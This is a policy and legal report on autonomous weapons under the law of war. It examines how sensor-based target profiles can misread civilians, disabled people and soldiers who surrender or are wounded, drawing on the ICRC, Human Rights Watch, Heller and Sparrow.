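# Autonomous weapons and human vulnerability: how a machine that misreads people can break the law of war, and what could prevent it

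## What the law of war asks of an attacker, and how an autonomous weapon chooses a target

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. It reacts to measurements, such as the heat of an engine, the outline of a vehicle or the speed of something crossing a field. International humanitarian law, also known as the law of war, consists of the treaties and customary rules that limit how parties to an armed conflict may fight and that protect people who are not, or are no longer, taking part in the fighting. This protection depends on facts about a person that a sensor may not detect. For example, a woman at the roadside may be protected because she is a civilian, and a man lying in a ditch because he is unconscious rather than taking aim. A sensor can sometimes pick up the relevant fact, but when a protected person and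 a lawful target produce nearly the same reading, an attack can break the law even though the weapon worked exactly as its designers intended.

### From activation to strike

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war, describes how an autonomous weapon works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure features of the surroundings such as heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound, and radio or radar signals. Software compares the readings with a target profile, a stored and generalised description of the kind of thing the weapon should hit. A profile might combine the shape and infrared signature of one type of military vehicle with its speed and direction. When the readings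 fit the profile, the weapon strikes without anyone approving that particular strike.

None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine works on the same principle, with a pressure plate as its sensor and a certain weight as its target profile. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

The user therefore chooses a description, a place and a period, but not the specific target, and she will probably not know in advance who or what will trigger a strike, or exactly when or where. Militaries have reasons to want such a weapon. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that it can operate without a communications link to an operator and that it shortens reaction times. But the user has to decide to use force earlier, based on assumptions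 about what conditions will be later.

According to the ICRC, for a strike to land where the law allows, the profile must describe only military objectives, the sensors must measure accurately, the software or fuse must respond correctly to the measurements, and the munition must hit what the system selected. Engineers can reduce the last three kinds of error without addressing legal questions. But if the profile fits an army lorry and a farmer's lorry equally well, the weapon will strike both even when everything else works perfectly. Better sensors may help here too by allowing a narrower profile, but only where they can measure the legally important difference.

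Official definitions mostly match this description. Sari (2026) quotes three similar ones, from the United States Department of Defense, the Red Cross and the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), where states negotiate in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally characterised such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to an AFP report in The Express Tribune (2026), 128 countries agreed on a defining text on 5 September 2026.

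According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that a system still falls under the characterisation when a person specifies only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to strike. The chair was responding to a possible loophole that came up that month. Someone could argue that a commander who orders a weapon to hit "tanks in this valley" has already selected the targets, so the weapon is not autonomous.

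Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find the usual definition of an autonomous weapon too broad for most purposes, because it covers missile interceptors, landmines and missiles that home in on radar emissions, some of which armies have had for decades. Boulanin and colleagues object to the word "lethal", since whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it. A broad definition is still useful for legal analysis, because it keeps attention on the fact that no human chooses the target, whatever technology the weapon uses.

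A drone that navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks the target, and neither is a missile that locks on to a target someone has already chosen. The ICRC also excludes decision-support systems, which are software that proposes targets while a person decides whether to attack.

The ICRC lists several autonomous weapons that armies already use: close-in weapon systems, which shoot down missiles at short range; active protection systems, which protect vehicles in the same way; and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until something fits their target profile. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) names Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun among the older systems with some autonomy. Mines are the main exception to the usual limits on such weapons. Militaries typically aim the others only at incoming projectiles, radars, warships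 and similar objects. Most operate where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out, and many stay fixed in one place. A human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can step in.

The present record of fairly careful use comes from narrow conditions, so we can infer little from it about a weapon that searches for people or lorries in a town. The ICRC sees armies loosening those conditions through offensive loitering munitions, swarms and artificial intelligence in targeting. It is hard for outsiders to establish how far this has gone because, as the news outlet Anews notes, public information does not always show how much a human was involved in a given attack.

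### The rules for attackers

States agreed in 2019 that the existing law of war applies in full to autonomous weapons. They have not agreed on binding rules specific to these weapons, and Anews reports that the convention's latest review conference gave the Geneva experts another two years to work on them. For now, an attacker has to look to the general rules, whose main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, printed in the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The Red Cross also regards the core of these rules as customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty.

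The first rule is distinction, which allows an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets this test by its nature, but a hotel meets it only by use, while troops sleep there. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Article 41 forbids attacks on combatants who surrender or whose wounds have left them defenceless.

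Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. (Whether such harm includes mental harm is a separate question.) Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a high death toll that nobody could have foreseen does not make an attack unlawful, and an attack can be unlawful even if everyone survives.

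Article 57 adds the duty of precautions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a lawful one
- choose means and methods of attack that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm
- refrain from launching an attack if they expect disproportionate harm

An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive, and must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker who did everything feasible and still hit a civilian by honest mistake has not necessarily broken the law. But she cannot use the excuse that her weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene if a slower one was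 available and would have spared civilians. The ICRC argues that the duty of precautions may oblige her to use the slower weapon in that situation.

Under the Protocol, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" are people. A machine has no legal duties, and when a weapon strikes the wrong person, the legal question is what its users and their state did or failed to do. Few participants in the debate dispute this. They disagree about how a person may carry out the duty, which Boulanin and colleagues treat as the central issue. On one reading, the law of war regulates only effects, so a military may combine humans and machines however it likes, provided the expected and actual results are lawful. On the other, the law also requires a person to make certain judgements, so handing them to software would be a breach even if the software performed well.

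The ICRC takes the second view. It cites provisions like Article 57, which expressly refer to those who plan or decide on an attack, and tests such as "excessive" and "definite military advantage", which call for evaluation in context. The text does not settle the argument, because one can also read Article 57 as establishing who is responsible for the attack while leaving open what tools that person may rely on. If the effects-based reading is right, the machine's legality depends on how often it errs compared with a soldier.

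### Two meanings of "disproportionate"

The word "proportionality" causes a lot of confusion because it means different things for soldiers and police officers. In the law of war, it compares civilian harm with military advantage. In policing, it means that officers may use no more force than the threat and the legitimate aim require. Human Rights Watch draws the policing standard from two United Nations texts, a 1979 code of conduct and the 1990 Basic Principles on the use of force. Force must be necessary as well as proportionate, and officers may intentionally use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life.

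Suppose an enemy soldier is eating breakfast at a desert outpost, with his rifle in a rack and no civilians for miles. In an armed conflict, the other side may ordinarily kill him, because he is a combatant who has not surrendered and there is no civilian harm to weigh. Police officers who found a wanted gunman in the same situation could not lawfully shoot him, because he threatens nobody at that moment and they can arrest him. If a family of herders were asleep in the next tent, the attacker would have to weigh the harm to them, but the fact that the soldier was eating breakfast would still make no legal difference.

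People who call a machine's response disproportionate often have the policing sense in mind, as when somebody shouts, runs or reaches into a pocket and the machine fires. In war, that complaint usually falls under a different rule, because proportionality in attack concerns the people around a lawful target. If the person attacked was a civilian taking no part in hostilities, the problem is one of distinction and of failure to verify the target, and no military advantage can make it lawful to attack a civilian deliberately. The policing standard can still apply to soldiers, for instance when they control a crowd in occupied territory, so a weapon built for combat could be used where its designers' legal assumptions no longer hold.

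### Judging every possible strike in advance

An ordinary attacker can look at a target, judge it and fire. With an autonomous weapon, the last thing a person does is activate it, and the target may not have appeared by then, which raises the question of when anyone applies the rules.

The ICRC holds that an attack begins at activation, and it counts each time the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack. Before switching the weapon on, the user must therefore assess whether every strike it might make would be lawful, whoever or whatever might trigger it, across the whole area and period of operation. This assessment must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. The argument is that a human has to make the legal assessment, and no human is involved after activation. Treaty rules on mines offer a precedent, since several apply from the moment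 someone lays the mine. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about where an "attack" starts and ends, and its position paper is not legally binding.

To illustrate this duty, suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy unit from moving infantry along a valley road. The unit has requisitioned civilian lorries, all of one common model. At 05:00 she can send loitering munitions to patrol eight kilometres of the road for four hours, with a target profile based on the model's length, its engine heat and a speed between 20 and 60 kilometres an hour. Reconnaissance the evening before showed only soldiers on the road. Three lorries pass that morning, and all fit the profile equally well.

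| Time | Who is in the lorry | Lawful target? |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20 | Twenty enemy soldiers on their way to the front | Yes. The lorry is a military objective by use, and the soldiers are combatants |
| 06:40 | The lorry's owner, who has just got it back, with a load of onions | No. The military use has ended |
| 08:10 | Two families fleeing a town where shelling began at 07:30 | No. They are civilians in a civilian vehicle |

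At 05:00 the commander cannot know that these particular lorries will come, but she has a duty to consider what could. Farmers drive their lorries once they have them back, and shelling makes families flee by road, so in a valley with a town and an active front both unlawful strikes were reasonably foreseeable. In a close parallel given by the ICRC, activating a weapon against a type of troop carrier is an indiscriminate attack when one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. The attack would still be indiscriminate if only soldiers happened to drive past.

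The possible strikes have to be few enough for a person to think through, and she can reduce them mainly by limiting the patrol's area and duration. If she ends the patrol at 06:00, and has good grounds to believe that the unit will keep its lorries until then and that the town will stay quiet, she can rule out the second and third strikes. If she confines the patrol to the two kilometres beyond the last farm track, fewer civilian vehicles can stray into it. A video link and a way to call off the strike would let her catch what she failed to foresee, provided she has enough time to look before the weapon strikes.

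She could also change the target profile to tanks. This removes most of the doubt about distinction, because a tank is a military objective by nature and remains one all morning, but proportionality is still uncertain. At 08:10 the tank may be stuck in the same traffic as the two families, and a strike that would have harmed no civilians at 05:20 could now kill eight people. Whether that harm is excessive depends on the military value of destroying this tank at this hour, which also changes as the battle moves. The ICRC allows a user to assess several strikes together only if they form part of one finite attack, as when several munitions hit the radars of a single air-defence system. Otherwise each strike needs its own justification. Partly for such reasons, the ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to military objectives by nature.

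Taken literally, a duty to ensure that every possible strike complies would rule out all weapons, because every weapon has some error rate. An artillery crew shelling a crossroads, for example, cannot guarantee who will be there when the shell arrives. The Protocol refers to feasible precautions and expected harm, and the ICRC's qualifier, "reasonably foreseeable", brings its duty somewhat closer to that standard. Read this way, the commander in the valley faces the artillery crew's problem on a much larger scale. She has to be right about eight kilometres of road, and anything that turns onto it, for four hours, while the crew has to be right about one crossroads for a minute or so.

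### What "lacking understanding" means

Critics often object that autonomous weapons do not understand what they are shooting at, but people have used the idea of understanding for very different purposes. Lundgren and Wood recount how the 2017 doctrine of Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let the ministry declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and intended to develop none. It has since softened the wording. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded a campaign against these weapons, ties understanding to emotion and argues that a machine without feelings could not predict the feelings or actions of others. That claim may be too strong, since software might learn to recognise raised hands without feeling anything. Testing would have to show whether it could do so reliably in smoke,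 at night, with a frightened man who raises only one hand.

In this report, a weapon lacks understanding when it fails to register or weigh a legally relevant fact about a person. The munitions over the valley road fail to register such a fact because a lorry's length and engine heat don't show who is inside. A system fails to weigh one when its camera records a soldier dropping his rifle but its software still classes him as an armed man. Soldiers can lack understanding in this sense too, sometimes because they are afraid or angry. Human Rights Watch concedes that a machine would not fire out of fear or anger. The definition leaves open whether a system would need feelings or consciousness to get such facts right.

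## A child with a toy gun, a frightened parent, a person with a disability: civilians whose behaviour is misread

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes a scene that lawyers have argued over for more than a decade. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. Human Rights Watch argues that a human soldier could identify with her fear, recognise the game and hold fire, whereas a machine might detect only two people with guns and a third running at it. The scene comes from an essay by the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who argue that when attackers cannot assume that everyone present is a combatant, they will often have to work out what people intend.

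### The mother and the toy guns

A camera and a microphone would capture much of this scene, including an adult running closer, two short figures holding rifle-shaped objects, and a raised voice. The soldier sees and hears much the same, but he also knows how families behave. Small children near a soldier are rarely fighters. A mother who thinks her children may be shot runs to them, even towards an armed soldier, and someone planning an attack doesn't usually shout at her accomplices first. He could be wrong about any of this, but together it gives him good reason to wait.

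If the weapon fires, the attack violates the rule of distinction, because the mother and children are civilians taking no part in the fighting. Whoever activated the weapon has probably also neglected the duties to verify targets and to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian.

A child who takes a direct part in hostilities can lose protection from attack, so the children's age alone does not determine whether the soldier may fire. Under ICRC guidance, the loss of protection depends on what the child does. The act must be designed to support one side of the conflict, which the ICRC judges by the act's objective purpose, not the child's state of mind. Marco Sassóli, an international lawyer, concludes from this that even if the mother were inciting hatred and the children wanted the soldier dead, he could not fire if it was apparent that the pistols were toys. The mother's fear and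 the children's play therefore matter as evidence of whether anyone is attacking the soldier. A weapon that could establish this in another way would not need to understand fear to comply with the law.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller responds to this scene by considering three versions of it. If the toys look like toys, the task is object recognition, which he thinks machines do well. He cites PatScan, a commercial threat detector that recognises some types of weapon, such as semi-automatic assault rifles, with nearly 95 per cent certainty. If the toys look exactly like AK-47s, the mother's words may show that the children are playing, and software that can interpret her language would do better than a foreign soldier who cannot. But if she shouts nothing as clear as "toy" or "play", Heller accepts that a human would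 be better at recognising that the children are playing a game.

That concession covers more cases than it seems to. Engine noise in the street may drown out the mother, so the second version easily becomes the third. A child may also be playing with a real rifle they have found. That is arguably not direct participation in hostilities either, and in that case even perfectly accurate object recognition leads to the wrong conclusion.

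Human Rights Watch claimed in 2012 that no technological fix could let a machine pick up on such cues, which now looks too confident. Software that describes photographs in ordinary sentences is common, and it can often label a scene as children playing. Testing would have to show how often it could do so through smoke, with a poor thermal camera, in the second or two before a weapon fires.

### People who do not move or answer as expected

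The soldier in the toy-gun scene benefits from having seen mothers and children before, but experience helps him much less when a person's behaviour is unusual. *The risks of autonomous weapons* (Díaz Figueroa, Henao Orozco and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem for people with disabilities and calls for new international law on these weapons. Two of the four authors have disabilities, and another survived a landmine. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots helped fund the article.

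They describe several ways in which a weapon could mistake a disabled civilian for a threat. The support for each varies a lot.

| What the person does or has | What could go wrong | What supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a wheelchair, crutches or a stick | Height, speed and reactions do not fit the pattern the software expects, or the device looks like a weapon | Inference. A United Nations expert on disability raised the question in 2021 |
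| Cannot hear a spoken order | The system treats silence or continued movement as defiance | Follows from the impairment, if the weapon relies on spoken orders. Soldiers and police have made the same mistake |
| Cannot see a light signal, or confuses its colours | The same | Follows from the impairment, if the weapon relies on lights |
| Shouts, freezes or moves unexpectedly because of a psychosocial impairment | The system classes the behaviour as threatening | Inference, with similar cases involving police |
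| Has eyes, skin, hands or speech that identification software handles badly | The system fails to identify the person | Experience with electronic devices and banks |
| Belongs to a group that the training data represent badly | The system makes more errors about that group | Measurements of civilian software, mostly for race and gender |

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has documented such bias in autonomous weapons, because nobody has used these weapons on a large scale. They think it would be intellectually dishonest to claim that the bias found in civilian software would not carry over. The civilian evidence is a fair reason to expect bias in the weapons, but it does not show how much, and it hardly justifies their statement that the weapons would "certainly" fail to take these differences into account.

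Human Rights Watch describes a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three commercial face-analysis programs determined a person's gender. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. A weapon would have a different task, and software from 2018 is a poor guide to error rates today.

The argument about warnings is much stronger, and it does not depend on biased data. If a commander sets a weapon to treat anyone who ignores three spoken orders as hostile, it will treat a deaf woman who cannot hear them as hostile every time, however carefully the designers trained it. The duty to give effective warning of attacks supports the same argument, because a warning she cannot perceive is not effective for her. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues cite a report by a network of disability organisations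 on Israel's 2014 operation in Gaza, in which 23 people with disabilities died and about 50 were injured. According to the network, this was partly because warnings by telephone and leaflet did not reach them as well as they reached others.

More data would probably help a system recognise crutches and wheelchairs, which are common and easy to photograph, but it would help less with conditions that vary from person to person. Meredith Whittaker and colleagues, whom the article quotes, argue that disability does not fit the fixed categories that datasets depend on. Human Rights Watch adds that a disability may change over time or appear only in certain surroundings. For example, a man may walk normally in the morning and drag a leg by evening.

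In the article's most concrete cases, people rather than machines misread civilians' behaviour. Soldiers in Cameroon shot a 43-year-old man with intellectual and hearing impairments because he did not answer their questions. Israeli police in Jerusalem shot dead an autistic Palestinian man, allegedly because he did not respond as they expected. A study of police violence in the United States between 2013 and 2015 estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of the people police killed had disabilities. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues use these cases to show what bias autonomous weapons would inherit and make worse. A supporter of the weapons could use the same cases to argue for replacing the soldiers. The authors answer that a person who acts on such a bias can at least be held to account.

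### The same misreading at a checkpoint

Suppose an army mounts an autonomous gun at a checkpoint in occupied territory. After dark, a deaf man with a metal crutch walks up the lane. A loudspeaker orders him to halt at 80, 60 and 40 metres, but he keeps walking at about a metre a second. The system has recorded an adult, a long metal object, a steady approach and three ignored orders.

Under the law of war he is a civilian. Failing to stop is not in itself an attack, and any doubt about his status counts in his favour. But policing standards may well apply here, because soldiers who check papers in occupied territory are doing police work. They would give him some protection even if he turned out to be an enemy fighter on his way home.

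In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch applied the policing test of necessity, proportionality and last resort to machines. Police may generally fire only at someone who poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and ignoring a loudspeaker falls far short of that. Shooting would not be the last resort either, because a soldier at the barrier could wave a torch, take cover and watch the man's hands, or send someone round to meet him.

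In 2025 Human Rights Watch saw little prospect of a machine that could defuse a standoff as a human can. Police officers weigh a suspect's background, mental state and demands, and they calm people down by appealing to their reason, emotions and interests. The organisation points out that video software sold for detecting weapons may miss tone of voice and facial expression.

It also predicts that people will behave differently in front of a machine. They may not know what to do, or may show fear, which the software could classify as threatening. This would also make the training data less reliable, because recordings of how civilians approach soldiers may not show how they approach an unattended gun.

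The claim about communication seems to me the weakest of these, because conversational software can already speak calmly in dozens of languages, and a designer could add lights, pictures on a screen and a barrier.

None of this would reach a deaf man looking at his feet, but it would reach many others. The stronger point is that an officer can do many things besides shoot, whereas a weapon exists to apply force.

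In discussing fake surrenders, Heller observes that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation and could wait longer than a soldier before firing. This would help the man with the crutch a great deal. But a commander sets the length of the wait, and she has soldiers sleeping behind the barrier. If she fears suicide bombers, she may set the gun to fire at 30 metres, and the man would lose that extra time.

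The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, says states should not develop or use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement unless they have established that the use respects the right to life.

### When almost everyone is a civilian

Even very accurate software can flag more civilians than fighters at a checkpoint, because so few of the people who pass are fighters. In a hypothetical month, 10,000 civilians and 50 fighters pass through, and a classifier is right 99 per cent of the time about each group. It wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians, or 100 people, and correctly flags about 50 fighters, so two in three of the people it flags are civilians.

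| Accuracy for each group | Civilians flagged | Fighters flagged | Civilians as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | about 48 | 91% |
| 99% | 100 | about 50 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 10 | about 50 | 17% |

If the gun were 99 per cent accurate and fired at everyone it flagged, it would shoot 100 civilians to stop 50 fighters. A commander who knew these figures could not claim that a flag removed doubt about a person's status.

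The same arithmetic applies to soldiers. If a sentry is also right 99 per cent of the time, two in three of the people he suspects are civilians. So the example gives no reason to prefer the sentry to the machine. Comparing them would require the error rates of both at the same checkpoint.

The example also assumes that a flag leads straight to a shot. If it leads to a soldier asking for papers, 100 mistakes a month are mostly a nuisance. A second check's errors are usually not independent of the first's. A deaf man who did not hear the first order, for example, will not hear the second. If the errors were independent, a second check with 99 per cent accuracy would wrongly flag only one of the 100 civilians.

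An average can also hide a group for whom the software works much less well. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 civilians use crutches, sticks or wheelchairs, and the classifier wrongly flags 30 of them. If it also wrongly flags 70 of the other 9,900, it is still right about 99 per cent of civilians, but those 100 people are about forty times as likely as the rest to be wrongly flagged. Human Rights Watch has a similar concern about young men. A system trained on military records in which nearly all the fighters are male may misclassify male civilians more often.

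It may not be possible to reach 99 per cent. PatScan's figure of nearly 95 per cent is for recognising a certain kind of gun, which does not establish whether someone is a fighter, because some civilians own guns and some fighters leave theirs at home. A single percentage also does not separate missed guns from false alarms, which are the errors that kill civilians at this checkpoint.

### Heller's case against the ideal soldier

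Heller argues that critics compare the machine with an idealised soldier. To spare the children with the toy guns, a soldier has to read their mother's expression as fear, recognise their behaviour as play, conclude that they are not taking part in hostilities, and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. In Heller's more realistic version, the soldier is a terrified new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen, old enough to kill him. This soldier is very likely to get at least one of the steps wrong.

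People tend to use their own feelings to interpret those they consider similar to themselves, and stereotypes to interpret those they consider different. This puts civilians facing a foreign army at risk of being misread. In experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues, participants had to decide quickly whether a man was holding a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet. They shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. They could tell guns from other objects equally well whether the man was Black or white, but they needed less certainty before shooting a Black man.

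Kevin Fleming and colleagues found that American military cadets mistook tools for weapons more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Other researchers have found that people often mistake fear for sadness and sadness for anger, so a soldier may also misread a frightened mother's face. Experience can make these errors more likely, since a soldier who has survived an ambush by a man with a rifle under his robes will probably overestimate the danger from the next man in robes.

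These are mostly laboratory results, and pressing a button in an experiment is very different from firing at a child. Applying them to combat is still reasonable, because exhaustion and fear are unlikely to improve snap judgements. Heller adds that bombardiers and artillery crews never see the people they kill, so a good deal of modern warfare already takes place without anyone reading a target's face.

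His standard is also hard to object to. He holds that a machine should comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers do, and he notes that several prominent critics accept this. He thinks that if machines did better, the duty to take constant care to spare civilians would oblige armies to use them.

He thinks it is only a matter of time before machines meet the standard, but his case for this is weaker, because he compares a soldier in realistic conditions with a machine that works perfectly. The noise that confuses the recruit would also drown out the mother's voice, and smoke would block the camera's view of the children. To show that machines can recognise uniforms, he cites a system that sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about the same as people. That result is weak evidence of how well the system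 would recognise a muddy jacket half hidden behind a wall.

The software could also reproduce stereotypes if its designers train it on records of whom frightened soldiers chose to shoot. A thousand copies of a weapon would all make the same mistake, unlike a single recruit, whose mistake is his own. But engineers who found the fault could correct every copy at once.

A fair test would show soldiers and machines the same staged scenes, at night and under time pressure. The soldiers would be tired, the cameras would be dirty, and the actors would include deaf people, wheelchair users and children with toys. The testers would count mistaken shots separately for each group of civilians.

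Such a test would miss the effect of compassion, the other half of the dispute. Human Rights Watch imagines a child who points a gun at a soldier. Shooting the child may be lawful, but the soldier might remember his own children and try to capture this one, or advance in a different direction. Heller replies that compassion is irrelevant to complying with the law, and that the harm done by stress and anger far outweighs the benefits of compassion. Heller also argues that compassion can itself lead to bad outcomes, since a soldier who spares the child may then see a friend shot dead.

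The claim that anger does more harm than compassion does good is very hard to check, because decisions not to fire, unlike killings, usually leave no evidence. Heller is right that the soldier who spares the child has done more than the law requires. But his standard is limited because it counts only violations, and so rates that soldier no higher than a machine that kills the child.

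## Soldiers who surrender or are wounded: protection that can begin within seconds

The law protects civilians at a checkpoint before they come into view, but it lets the other side attack a soldier at almost any time, even while he is asleep, until he surrenders or is too badly hurt to defend himself. Attacking him then becomes illegal, although his uniform and body heat are the same as they were a few seconds earlier. A weapon can therefore correctly identify him as an enemy soldier and still kill him illegally.

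### Who is out of the fight

Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a person is hors de combat (French for "out of the fight") if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because he is unconscious, wounded or sick. He loses his protection from attack if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit Article 36, points out that the duty to verify targets also covers soldiers who are hors de combat.

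Article 41 covers anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat, so the test is what a reasonable attacker would have noticed. During the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks with plough blades filled in trenches and buried Iraqi soldiers who had tried to surrender. The United States Department of Defense later relied on this test, arguing that a soldier who fights until the last possible moment takes the risk that nobody will see or understand his surrender in time.

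This test is harder to apply to an autonomous weapon. A rifleman who cannot see a raised hand through smoke is not at fault. But a commander who sends a weapon that cannot detect raised hands even in clear weather has chosen that limitation, and it is hard to see why it should count as a circumstance that excuses her.

Protection under Article 41 depends on what a soldier intends and communicates, or on what he is still physically able to do. He does not have to look like a civilian or even be unarmed. A soldier taken by surprise can surrender by raising his arms while he still has a rifle on him. A wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. Retreating soldiers are also lawful targets, because they can regroup and fight again. Sensors can easily measure the direction in which someone is moving, but it is a poor guide to whether he is protected, because a soldier moving towards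 the enemy may be surrendering.

The ICRC gives several examples of protected soldiers whose behaviour a weapon could misread. It compares the first with a soldier preparing to attack, and similar comparisons are easy to find for the others.

| What the protected soldier does | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| Lays down his weapon and raises his hands | A soldier lifting his weapon to his shoulder to fire |
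| Gestures incoherently because of unbearable pain | A soldier signalling to his comrades |
| Lies unconscious | A soldier lying still to take aim |
| Moves towards the enemy line to surrender and get medical care | A soldier attacking |

The user of an autonomous weapon has to assess a soldier's status when she activates the weapon, but that status can change within seconds. He may be fighting at that moment and unconscious by the time a munition reaches him, possibly because another munition from the same launch has just wounded him.

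The ICRC concludes that only humans can reliably assess the context of such gestures. Its examples support this claim about technology to different degrees. Two seconds of video will show the first soldier lowering his rifle rather than raising it, and software could learn the difference. The unconscious man is a harder case, because he and a sniper may both be motionless, and a human looking at the same picture might not be able to tell them apart either.

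### No single sign of surrender

The law does not prescribe a signal for surrender. A definition in the ICRC's online casebook lists raising one's hands, throwing away one's weapons and showing a white flag, but also allows "any other suitable fashion". This flexibility helps soldiers, since a man with a broken arm cannot raise both hands, but it also means designers cannot give a weapon a complete list of valid signs.

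States disagree even about what a white flag means. A survey of national practice by the lawyer Russell Buchan, cited in the ICRC's position paper, found that Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic regard it as a sign of surrender, while the United States, Canada and Côte d'Ivoire regard it as a request to negotiate. Britain's military manual says that the flag legally means a wish to communicate, but that in practice it has come to mean surrender when individual soldiers or a small party show it during fighting. States agree much more widely that laying down weapons and raising hands signals surrender.

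During the battle for Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took to be a surrender. Argentine fire killed all three. Apparently one group of Argentines wanted to surrender and another did not, and those who fired may not have known about the flag. Even a weapon that recognised the flag perfectly could not have used it to identify which of the men nearby had surrendered.

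An attacker must also respect a clear surrender when he cannot take anyone prisoner, but this rule is not always understood. In Iraq, the crew of an American Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents had got out of a truck wanting to surrender. A military lawyer wrongly advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. People on the ground may, however, have to work harder to make their intention clear when surrendering to an aircraft.

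### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow examined what all this means for autonomous weapons. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, assumes for the sake of argument that such weapons can distinguish military from civilian objects very accurately in at least some settings. He deals with the ethics of using them and leaves their legality to others. His argument runs roughly as follows:

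1. It is wrong to attack soldiers who have clearly indicated that they want to surrender.
2. To avoid doing so, a weapon must recognise what its targets are doing as well as what they are.
3. The actions that indicate surrender vary with the country and the type of unit, so the weapon must recognise an intention behind them.
4. Soldiers sometimes pretend to surrender, so the weapon must also tell real intentions from feigned ones.
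5. Machines will probably find this very difficult for years, perhaps decades.
6. So, wherever targets might surrender, it may be wrong to use autonomous weapons unless something else makes up for this weakness.

The first premise is based on the lives that surrender saves, including those of soldiers on the winning side, who would otherwise have to keep fighting. Sparrow illustrates the second with an imagined weapon that identifies an enemy soldier as a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This might work well for finding soldiers, but it could also pick out a man who has just dropped his rifle at his feet, because the rifle may still be within half a metre of him.

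According to Sparrow, a soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control. He also intends the enemy to see this, and to make it so plain that failing to see it would be negligent or unreasonable. If he is sincere, the signal itself makes him hors de combat, much as saying "I resign" ends a game of chess.

Feigned surrender is a form of perfidy, the abuse of the law's protections to gain a military advantage. The law forbids it because soldiers tricked once are unlikely to trust the next white flag. If a weapon held its fire whenever someone raised his hands, enemy troops could raise theirs when it arrived and resume fighting after it left.

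If the weapon cannot take prisoners, soldiers who sincerely surrender to it would be entitled to rejoin the war if nobody came to collect them within a reasonable time. Sparrow worries that armies would then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he thinks would be disastrous.

The fifth premise is the most out of date. In 2015 Sparrow wrote that even the most sophisticated computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving machine in natural light. Software that follows people's limbs in live video is now common, and in good conditions it could probably detect raised hands. Sparrow thinks a sufficiently sophisticated machine could do whatever humans can, so he never said the task was impossible in principle. The difficulties with context and pretence are more lasting, because a clearer picture of a white flag does not show whether the man holding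 it is sincere.

The difficulty of the task also depends on how well a machine must perform, and Sparrow describes three possible standards. The least demanding is to match actual soldiers, who are sometimes negligent. A stricter one is to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check. The strictest is near-perfection, on the grounds that a soldier who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all.

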